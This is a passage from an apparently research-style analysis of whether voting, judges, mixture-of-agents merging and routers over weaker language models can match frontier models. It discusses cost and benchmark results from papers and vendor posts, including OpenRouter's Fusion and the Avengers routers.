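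GLM-5.2 is itself well below the frontier. According to Suvarna and colleagues, the best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard complete 87.4% of tasks. Even with 32 attempts and a perfect checker, the 9-billion-parameter model falls about 26 points short of that score.

### Imperfect tests put a limit on accuracy

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling from the worked example on real programs. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the thorough tests determined which solutions counted as correct. One exercise asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests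 contained no decimals.

Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several weaker models, even the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. These models can't match GPT-4o through more attempts unless the tests improve.

Extra attempts can even make results worse if wrong answers do damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the checker. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. A model solves the easy exercises in its first few attempts, so the passing programs found later come mostly from hard exercises, where they are more likely to be wrong.

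Iyengar repeated the comparison on 17 models and got a result that seems to contradict the first. Wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the HumanEval tests, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can still be lower for a stronger model. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. A developer who replaces one small model with a better one should therefore measure the checker's errors again, since tests that caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

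The checker sets the limit, so better tests raise it. In the worked example, a checker that passes 0.2% of wrong answers instead of 2% would raise the limit from 72% to 96%. The problem of wrong answers passing nearly disappears for formal proofs. A proof in a language such as Lean is code that a small, strict program can verify line by line, and if the program accepts the proof, the proof is valid. The program may reject a nearly correct proof, but the model can try again. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts, proved more theorems than GPT-4o did with one attempt.

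### Choosing without an exact checker

Most work has no proof checker or complete tests, so a developer has to rely on a vote, a trained scorer or another language model acting as judge. The table shows how much of the available gain these methods recovered. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model and task | Attempts | One attempt | Right answer among the attempts | Right answer chosen | Source |
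|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 10,000 | 27 | 98.4 | 41.4 | Brown and colleagues; Iyengar |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier command-line tasks | 32 | 42.0 | 85.0 | 54.2 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | 21.6 | 56.2 | 35.8 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 76.4 | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |

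In the two command-line rows, Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts. On one task it succeeded once in 32 tries but rated 31 of the 32 as successes. When GLM-5.2 judged the attempts instead, the score on the easier set rose from 54.2% to 64.6%. GLM-5.2 scores 72.8% when it attempts each task once itself, so a developer who can afford to use it as the judge would do better to have it do the tasks. These judges only read a record of each attempt, and a judge that ran its own tests might do better.

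GPT-5.4 nano's result is the most encouraging in the table. The selection method uses critics to reject bad solutions, then compares the survivors in pairs and returns the one that wins the most comparisons. It recovered 78% of the possible gain without access to the benchmark's tests. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct solution among the eight attempts. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because a model that is right two times in three produces many fewer wrong answers that a judge could accept by mistake.

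Giving the judge more information can also help. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a fixed set of solutions from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and let the judge look at the software project as well as the proposed changes. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, compared with coverage of 79.2%.

Adding judges is less dependable because judges, like voters, share mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the final results. On GPQA's science questions, however, nine judgements added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

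Trained scorers can also be excellent in one subject and poor in another. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines many weak judges and scorers into one score. In Iyengar's analysis, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score scored 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for ordinary judges. On GPQA, it scored about 43%, worse than a single judge.

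*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap and frontier judges on proofs written in ordinary language, and found that several cheap systems were no worse than the frontier ones, allowing a margin of five percentage points. The validation sample covered only 30 problems, but the result suggests that a composite of weaker models could sometimes check its own work, at least in mathematics.

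### What if the frontier model also gets more attempts?

Many of the comparisons above give the weaker model dozens or hundreds of attempts and the stronger one a single try. When both get the same number of attempts, the gap between them can widen or narrow as that number grows. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and a strong one 30%. The gap in coverage is 25 points after one attempt, 57 points after ten (40% against 97%), and 8 points after 50. A tester's choice of how many attempts to allow can therefore make the weak model look far behind or nearly equal.

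Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts per task. Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the easier command-line tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 solved 92.0%, so with perfect selection the gap between them fell from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0. When the models had to choose among the attempts themselves, the small models recovered at most 47% of the gain possible with perfect selection, and GLM-5.2 recovered at least 52%. Applying these limits to each model's own attempts gives Tmax-9B a score of at most 69% and GLM-5.2 at least 83%. The gap is then at least 14 points, not much smaller than with one attempt each.

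Frontier models can gain from retries too. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the spreadsheets that junior auditors fill in. The best model passed 69% of the tasks in one attempt, but only 44% in all eight attempts. It must have had both passes and failures on more than a quarter of the tasks, where a retry could have turned a failure into a pass. An audit firm has no automatic checker for this work, so a person would have to find the good attempt, whether it came from a frontier model or a weaker one.

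Comparing models at equal spending is fairer than comparing them at equal attempts, because a weak model's main attraction is its low price. In 2024, Brown and colleagues spent $10.80 in total on five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and fixed 29.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. However, the benchmark's own tests were used to pick out the successful attempts, and the comparison includes no cost for that step.

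With an imperfect checker, a stronger model becomes the better choice as the budget grows. Iyengar simulated such a checker for competition mathematics, where one answer from Llama-3-70B-Instruct costs about as much as eight from the 8-billion-parameter version. On a budget too small for one answer from the larger model, three answers from the smaller one reached 36% accuracy. On large budgets, always using the larger model was close to the best possible choice. Adding a second weak model helps little, because weak models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 1.6 points, but would have gained 5 if the two models failed independently.

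The cost of choosing among attempts can also cancel out the savings from using a smaller model. With eight attempts and a moderate amount of judging, GPT-5.4 nano solved 76.2% of SWE-bench Verified at $1.10 per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared this with a published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from late 2025, which solved 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The tests used different settings, so the five-cent difference means little, but the small model had no clear price advantage.

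## Does having one model merge the answers of several beat a frontier model?

A vote, or a checker that picks among attempts, can only return an answer that a component model has already written. In a mixture-of-agents, an aggregator model reads the drafts and writes a new answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the design with six open-weight models working in three layers:

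1. Each of the six models answers the user's question without seeing the others' work.
2. Each of the six receives the question again, together with all six drafts, and writes a new answer.
3. One model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, receives the question and the six new answers and writes the final reply.

Models in the second and third layers are instructed to write a single accurate reply, to keep in mind that some drafts may be biased or wrong, and not to simply copy them. The models need no further training, because ordinary software passes the text from one layer to the next.

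This takes 13 model calls, and most of the input is other models' drafts. With a question of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000, as in the first section, the 13 calls use 90,500 input tokens and 26,000 output tokens. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices that costs 44 cents, about four times the 10.5 cents for one answer from Claude Fable 5.1. Dropping the middle layer reduces the cost to 17 cents, which is still more than Fable 5.1. The user also sees nothing until the last layer starts writing. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers to shorten the wait, since the first merge brings most of the improvement.

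### Why the ceiling on voting doesn't apply

A vote, router or cascade always fails on a question that every member gets wrong, but a merged answer can still be right. Suppose a question asks for two dates. One model gets only the first date right and another gets only the second. Both answers are wrong, but an aggregator that takes the right date from each will answer correctly.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen1.5-110B-Chat the same drafts and asked it either to pick the best one or to write a new answer. The new answers scored significantly higher. They also tended to share more wording with the drafts that the grader scored highest, so the model seems to select good material as well as combine it.

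A merged answer can also be worse than the drafts. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solved 69.6% of competition mathematics problems on its own. The score fell to 68.4% when Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, merged six of the first model's drafts.

The choice of aggregator can matter more than the choice of proposer. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the same six proposers, scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model wrote the final answer. When only the proposer changed, they ranged from 53.3% to 63.8%. A good proposer is also not always a good aggregator. WizardLM-2-8x22B was the best proposer of the six but scored only 52.9% as the aggregator.

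### The 2024 result against GPT-4o

Those scores come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of what people ask chatbots. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each of a system's answers with one from an earlier version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that the system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such graders tend to favour long answers, so people usually quote the benchmark's length-corrected win rate.

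| System | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, three layers | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| The same, with GPT-4o writing the final answer | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B alone (best member) | 51.3% | 62.3% |

On the corrected measure, a composite of weaker models beat GPT-4o, which was a frontier model at the time, by 7.6 points. A cheaper two-layer version scored 59.3% and cost about as much to run as GPT-4o.

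The result depends heavily on the length correction. Without it, WizardLM alone beats the six-model composite. Letting GPT-4o write the final answer adds 19 points to the uncorrected win rate but less than one point to the corrected rate. On MT-Bench, another test graded by GPT-4, the composite scored 9.25 out of 10, between GPT-4o at 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo at 9.31. The composite's score varied by about 0.1 between runs, so these differences mean little.

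A bigger problem with AlpacaEval is that tuning can probably raise a model's score by teaching it to write the kind of answer the grader prefers. Li and colleagues later reported that a version of Google's Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters, which other researchers had tuned on preferences between answers, scored 76.7% with a single call. That is 19 points above GPT-4o and almost 12 above the six-model composite. It is hard to believe that this model was more capable than GPT-4o in general.

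A high AlpacaEval score is therefore poor evidence of frontier ability, for composites and single models alike. An aggregator that reads six drafts can easily write a fuller and better organised answer than any of them, and a grader may reward this even if the answer is no more correct. Wang and colleagues point out that the corrected win rate ranks models almost exactly as human judges do, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary chat models, but a much weaker one once developers start tuning models to win this kind of comparison.

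### Different models, or one good model several times?

Even if the 2024 gain was real, it may not have come from using different models. Wang and colleagues thought it did, because in a two-layer system six drafts from six models scored 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six drafts from one model. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with WizardLM, the strongest of the six, as the single model. Its six drafts scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixed group using the same aggregator. They call this single-model version Self-MoA.

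The two papers probably disagree because they repeated different models. Wang and colleagues don't name theirs, but it scored 56.7%, the same as Qwen1.5-110B-Chat in their table of proposer scores. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that table, higher than the mixed group's 61.3%. So the 2024 results already suggested that repeating the best proposer was better than mixing models.

Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Different models contribute ideas that one model would miss, but including them usually adds weaker drafts. In their comparison, WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, whereas the six models averaged 37%, so the mixed group's variety had to make up for a 16-point drop in average quality.

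One might expect mixing to help more when each model is strong in a different area. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one strong at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. The general-knowledge model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, merged the answers.

| System | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
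| Best of the 13 mixtures for the task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Drafts from the best member, merged by Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Drafts from the best member, merged by that member | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

None of the mixtures beat merging drafts from the best model for the task. In code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from that model. Merging that model's drafts raised its score by about three points in general knowledge and code, but by almost nothing in mathematics.

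A developer has to know what kind of question is coming to use the best model for each task. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a pool of all three kinds of question, using only the model with the best overall average for the repeated drafts. Two of the 13 mixtures beat this single-model approach, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, but margins that small could easily be luck when 13 mixtures are tested.

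They also measured the trade-off directly, using more than 70 sets of drafts for each kind of task. Quality was the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. A regression then estimated how much the merged score changed when one of the two rose by one standard deviation and the other stayed fixed:

| | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Mathematics |
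|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | +2.6 points | +4.5 points | +4.7 points |
| Higher diversity | +1.8 points | +1.4 points | +2.8 points |

Diversity helps on all three tasks, but quality helps more. Mixing should therefore help when the added models are about as good as the original one. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an aggregator processed 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and then drafts from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was equally accurate, raised the score by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

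Mixing equally accurate models doesn't always help, though. In another test with the same two models, combining three drafts from each scored 70.7%, while combining six from Llama alone scored 71.3%. Llama's drafts may have been more useful to the aggregator than its own accuracy suggested, as WizardLM's were.

### When mixing does help

Chen's matched-quality comparison is a fairer test of mixing models. Three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The six models in the pool were between 74% and 86.5% accurate. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, but only 0.42 between different models. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the data, and the mixed group won every time, by 1 to 5 points.

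This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because Chen removed most of the difference in quality between models that made Li's mixtures fail. It supports combining different models of similar quality, but it is only indirect evidence about merging, because Chen appears to have combined the multiple-choice answers by voting rather than asking a model to rewrite them.

*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) reports similar gains in a broader test. It compared four groups of three models with repeated answers from the best member of each group, on the same budget. The mixed groups scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher, even though the best member was chosen after the results were known, which favours the single model. These gains required a new method of combining answers. The strongest rival method that didn't require knowing the best member in advance scored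 3.2 to 6.2 points lower, so even with that method, at least some of the groups would have scored below their best member.

A single model can also use the extra computation to think for longer instead of answering repeatedly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single model with multi-agent systems on questions that require connecting several facts. Each was allowed the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single model did better. In one of the multi-agent systems, several agents answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. A mixture that beats a short answer from its best member may still lose to that member when it thinks for longer.

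### OpenRouter's test on research tasks

The most prominent recent claim for merging concerns Fusion, a commercial service from OpenRouter, the platform Chen used to collect answers. Each model on a Fusion panel searches the web and writes its own answer. A judge model then lists where the answers agree, where they contradict each other and what each one missed, and a model uses that list to write the final answer.

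In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, Thomas (2026) announced the service for OpenRouter on 29 May and reported results on 100 research tasks. Three budget models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored 63.8% when Gemini 3 Flash merged their answers, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.5, the best single model in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together scored 66.0%.

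No frontier model took part in the budget panel, yet the panel beat every frontier model in the test and scored almost 22 points more than its best member, Gemini 3 Flash.

Research tasks suit merging because a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The tasks come from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that the search company Perplexity built from real requests to its research tool. The grader checks each answer against about 39 criteria, roughly half of which concern specific facts. As a rough illustration, if the criteria all counted equally and the three budget models met 42%, 41% and 27% of them independently (their scores in the May test), 75% of the criteria would be met by at least one draft (1 − 0.58 × 0.59 × 0.73). An aggregator that kept most of the good material could score far above any of the three models without discovering anything new.

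By mid-June, the picture was quite different. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, updated the test with newer models and a tool for running code:

| System | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three budget models, merged | 63.8% (Gemini 3 Flash writes) | 64.7% (Opus 4.8 writes) |
| Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, merged | 66.0% (Opus 4.7) | 67.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, two runs merged | not tested | 65.5% |
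| Claude Fable 5 alone | not tested | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus alone | 50.3% (Opus 4.7) | 58.8% (Opus 4.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0% | 43.1% |

Between the May and June tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose by almost 20 points and Kimi K2.6's by 26, but the score of the panel containing them rose by less than one. The panel's lead over its best member shrank from 22 points to 4. Much of the lead in May may have come from a test set-up in which the budget models did unusually badly by themselves. Thomas was surprised by DeepSeek's new score and doesn't explain why it rose so much. The June panel also used a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its final answer, so it no longer consisted only of weaker models.

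As a baseline, the June test also merged two answers from the same model. Two runs of Opus 4.8, merged by Opus 4.8, scored 6.7 points more than one run. Replacing one of the runs with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points. So about three quarters of the improvement over a single Opus run came from running twice and merging, and the rest from using a different model. The merged Opus runs also scored slightly higher than the budget panel and about the same as Fable 5.

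The posts also lack other baselines. Neither merges several answers from GPT-5.5 alone or from DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, so the value of mixing the budget models is unknown. Neither tests Opus 4.8 with a single draft from DeepSeek, which would separate the frontier writer's contribution from the panel's. The posts give no margins of error either, although some differences are only a few points on 100 tasks.

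As in Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a weaker model brought no overall benefit. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 43.5% alone, to the panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the score from 66.0% to 65.9%. The larger panel did better on academic questions and product comparisons but worse on general knowledge and most other subjects.

### How far can the Fusion scores be trusted?

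OpenRouter sells the product it was testing, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. Style is less likely to sway this grading than AlpacaEval's simple choice between two answers, because the criteria are detailed and errors can lose points. Bias is still possible, though, since in May Gemini 3 Flash wrote the budget panel's final answer, so the grader and the writer were both Gemini models. Thomas later checked the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found the grading satisfactory, but published no scores from the check.

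Some models also found the benchmark's grading criteria during web searches, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Thomas blocked those pages before collecting the June results. The May post doesn't mention the problem or a block, so its scores may be less reliable.

The amount of work a model is allowed to do on each task can also change the ranking. Steel.dev, which tracks published benchmark scores, lists Opus 4.7 alone at 77.7% on DRACO and Opus 4.8 at 80.4%, well above any Fusion panel. Anthropic ran those tests at maximum effort, with Opus 4.6 as the grader. According to Thomas, changing the grader can move a DRACO score by 10 to 25 points, so these scores don't show that Opus alone beats Fusion. But OpenRouter had fixed the number of tool calls each model could make, and Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with more calls. A fair comparison would let the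 single model spend as much as the whole panel.

That comparison is especially relevant because a Fusion request costs the sum of all the panel's calls and the judge's, according to OpenRouter's *Fusion* page. Thomas reports that the June budget panel cost half as much as Fable 5 and came within one percentage point of its score. That is a useful saving on research reports, even if the panel needs Opus 4.8 to write them. Fusion is also slower, often taking two to three times as long as an ordinary call. Thomas says Fusion can't simply replace Fable, because Fable is strongest on long-horizon tasks, which DRACO doesn't include.

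### Replications and later models

Other developers have copied the design, but there is little independent evidence that a panel of weaker models can match a frontier model. *Beyond One Model* (2026), from vLLM, describes a version of Fusion for vLLM's open-source routing software. It cites OpenRouter's scores as a useful signal but notes that they are not results from vLLM's software.

TrustedRouter's *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* tries to reproduce OpenRouter's result on the same 100 tasks. Its code is public, so anyone can inspect and rerun the test, which is an improvement on a vendor's blog post. But its main panel adds GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to OpenRouter's three budget models, so even a score above Fable 5's wouldn't show what the budget models can do without help from frontier models. TrustedRouter also graded each answer only once, whereas OpenRouter averaged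 three gradings.

A test with later models has the same problem. In LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, a panel of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed 14 of 21 command-line tasks, compared with 9 for a single model. The sample is small, and the panel cost far more to run. Of the panel's $92 total, $70 went to Fable 5, which wrote a draft and merged the results on almost every turn. That $70 alone was more than the cost of the entire single-model run.

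## Can a router over smaller models outperform the strongest single model?

A router avoids most of the computation needed to merge several models' answers, because it calls only one model for each question. It can beat its best model only if other models correctly answer some of the questions that the best one gets wrong, and if the router can identify those questions before any model answers.

### How a router learns which model to use

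Early routers, such as RouteLLM from 2024, mostly chose between a strong model and a weak one. Later routers choose from larger pools, and many of them train a neural network to predict which models will answer a question correctly. Clustering does the same job without training a network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Avengers*, built a router this way:

1. They collected questions with known answers and ran every model in the pool on them.
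2. An embedding model turned the text of each question into a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorted the questions into 64 groups with similar lists.
4. They recorded each model's score in each group.
5. For a new question, the software computes the embedding, finds the nearest group and calls the model with the highest score in that group.

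The router relies on the assumption that a model that did well on similar questions will do well on the new one. It never estimates whether a model can answer the new question in particular. To add a model to the pool, a developer only has to run it on the stored questions.

The number of groups matters slightly. With a single group, the router would send every question to the best model overall, while with thousands, each group would hold too few questions to rank the models. Avengers-Pro, a later version, sorted about 1,800 stored questions into 60 groups, or about 30 per group. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 30 questions has a standard error of about eight points, so a group can show that one model is much better at those questions but not that it is slightly better. Avengers-Pro reduces this noise by adding up each model's scores over the four groups nearest to the question.

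Avengers-Pro also takes price into account. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond GPT-5*, give each model a score in each group:

score = *α* × accuracy + (1 − *α*) × (1 − cost)

The software rescales accuracy and cost within the group so that the highest value of each among the models becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Cost is the total bill for answering the group's questions, so it reflects both token price and answer length. The developer sets *α* between 0 (only cost matters) and 1 (only accuracy matters).

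Suppose that in one group, model A is right 90% of the time and costs $10, model B is right 80% of the time and costs $4, and model C is right 50% of the time and costs $1. The scores are then:

| *α* | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | C |

The rescaling can exaggerate small differences in accuracy. If the three models were right 90%, 89% and 88% of the time, the best would get 1 for accuracy and the worst 0. At *α* = 0.8 the router would still choose model A, which costs ten times as much as model C, for a gain of two percentage points in accuracy.

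### Ten small models against GPT-4.1

The original Avengers is the clearest test of routing among only smaller models. Its software picked ten open-weight models from 22 candidates, favouring those that ranked near the top in many groups. Each of the ten has 7.6 to 9.4 billion parameters. Six are general-purpose models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B, Granite-3.1-8B and Cogito v1 8B. The other four are more specialised: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for programming, Fin-R1 for finance, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical for medicine, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

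Zhang and colleagues mainly compared the router with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released as its flagship in April 2025. They used 70% of each dataset to set up the router and the remaining 30% to test it, and averaged the results over five random splits. The model the router chose answered each question ten times, and its most common answer counted as the final one.

| Dataset | Best small model for that dataset | Avengers | GPT-4.1 |
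|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.7% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 93.0% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| LiveMathBench (mathematics) | 65.7% | 65.7% | 52.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% |
| KORBench (logic) | 52.0% | 56.0% | 48.5% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 76.1% | 76.1% | 84.4% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 80.0% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
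| ARC Challenge (school science) | 92.2% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 61.9% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.2% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| FinQA (finance) | 70.9% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 72.9% | 73.9% | 88.8% |
| EmoryNLP (emotion in dialogue) | 41.3% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| MELD (emotion in dialogue) | 59.6% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Average | 69.6% | 70.5% | 69.2% |

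Avengers won on nine of the 15 datasets. Routing also added almost ten points over its best member, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 60.9% with the same ten answers per question. The votes and mixtures in earlier sections rarely gained nearly as much over their best members. Routing did so well here because the members have very different strengths. The DeepSeek model scored 61.7% on AIME, where no other member got above 15%, but only 40.9% on medical questions, where UltraMedical scored 72.9%.

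Most of the ten points came from recognising the subject. Always using the best small model for each dataset would have given an average of 69.6%, and the router scored only about one point higher. On mathematics, the router did no better than the DeepSeek model, which alone beats GPT-4.1 on all three mathematics datasets.

Avengers' lead over GPT-4.1 is 1.3 points, and it depends on one suspicious score. GPT-4.1 got 57.7% on MBPP, while the older GPT-4o got 82.6% and GPT-4.5 got 86.7%. GPT-4.1 also got 92.1% on HumanEval, another test of short programming exercises, so its low MBPP score may reflect a problem with the format of its answers. If GPT-4.1 had equalled GPT-4o on MBPP, its average would have been 70.9%, slightly higher than Avengers'.

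Avengers also voted over ten answers per question, while GPT-4.1 apparently gave one. In a separate test without the programming tasks, the router averaged 67.0% across four subject areas with ten answers and 59.2% with one. GPT-4.1's scores, averaged the same way, come to 65.3%, so the small models were about six points behind with routing alone and slightly ahead with repeated answers.

The comparison also included only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, leaving out a harder opponent, the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. This matters most in mathematics, where Avengers used a reasoning model against rivals that were not reasoning models.

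Routing among the ten models worked much better than merging their answers. A mixture-of-agents built from the same models averaged 56.7%, lower than the best member alone. Limiting it to the three best models for each task raised the average only to 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small models' short context windows and weakness at following instructions, which make it hard for an aggregator to use several drafts. On five further datasets, the router averaged 74.4%, compared with 68.0% for the best member, but the paper gives no GPT-4.1 scores for those datasets.

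### A pool that includes GPT-5

Avengers-Pro addresses a different question, because its pool includes the model it is compared against. The eight models in the pool are two versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and two versions of the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues tested them on six benchmarks covering science, programming, factual recall, abstract puzzles and customer service. The strongest model was GPT-5-medium, which is GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort.

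| System | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-medium alone | 62.3% | $47.96 |
| Avengers-Pro, *α* = 1 | 66.7% | $47.13 |
| Avengers-Pro, *α* = 0.53 | 62.7% | $35.05 |
| Avengers-Pro, *α* = 0.39 | 56.2% | $17.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 56.1% | $94.87 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) alone | 48.1% | $13.99 |

The paper's headline gain of 7% is relative to GPT-5-medium's score and amounts to 4.4 percentage points. More than half of the gain comes from one benchmark, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, where the router scored 59.7%, GPT-5-medium scored 44.4%, and no other model in the router's pool scored above 33.1%. To gain 15 points, the router would have had to pick out many of the puzzles that GPT-5-medium fails but a generally weaker model solves.

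Part of that gain may be due to scoring, because the team seem to have tested the single models on whole benchmarks but the router only on the 30% of questions held back for testing. For example, GPT-5-medium's 84.85% on GPQA-Diamond equals 168 correct answers out of the benchmark's full 198 questions, whereas the held-back part has about 60. ARC-AGI would also have had only about 60 test puzzles in each split, so its result is less certain than those of the larger benchmarks.

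The gain on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, is easier to explain because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8% and GPT-5-medium 47.6%. A router can gain seven points just by sending factual questions to Gemini. Using the best model for each of the six benchmarks would give an average of 63.5%, 1.2 points more than GPT-5-medium. The remaining 3.2 points of the router's gain require choosing the right model for individual questions within a benchmark, mostly on ARC-AGI.

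The router's cost savings are more useful in practice. At *α* = 0.53, it matched GPT-5-medium's accuracy at 27% lower cost. At *α* = 0.39, it kept about 90% of that accuracy at 63% lower cost. As *α* falls, the router sends more questions to the two Qwen3 models, whose tokens cost a small fraction of GPT-5's. These results don't show that the smaller models could replace GPT-5, because the router often calls GPT-5 when accuracy has priority, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the pool without it.

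### The same test for ten routers

Developers usually test a router on their own choice of models and questions, which makes results hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten routing methods on the same data, almost 400,000 answers from 33 models across 21 datasets. Some of the team also developed Avengers and Avengers-Pro, which were both tested and did well.

In a pool of 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, the best four routers performed about equally well, and all came close to the result of picking the best model for each dataset. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters made no significant difference. Both results suggest that the routers mainly recognise broad subjects, since even a tiny embedding model can tell a mathematics problem from a programming task.

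The other pool has 13 leading models, including GPT-5, the most accurate on average. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, and the largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%. These are best cases, because Li and colleagues tried various settings for each router and reported the one with the highest accuracy or the lowest cost. Several routers never matched GPT-5 at any setting.

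OpenRouter's commercial router did worst, with an accuracy about three quarters of GPT-5's (24.7% lower). OpenRouter chooses the models in the pool and users can't change them, so the result depends on the pool as well as the routing method, and is poor evidence about the method alone.

The tests of the small models used only 15 of the 21 datasets, leaving out those on which every small model did badly. That is reasonable for comparing routers, since no router can do well when every model it can choose from fails. But it makes the results less useful for judging whether small models can replace a frontier model, because a frontier model's advantage is likely to be largest on the missing datasets.

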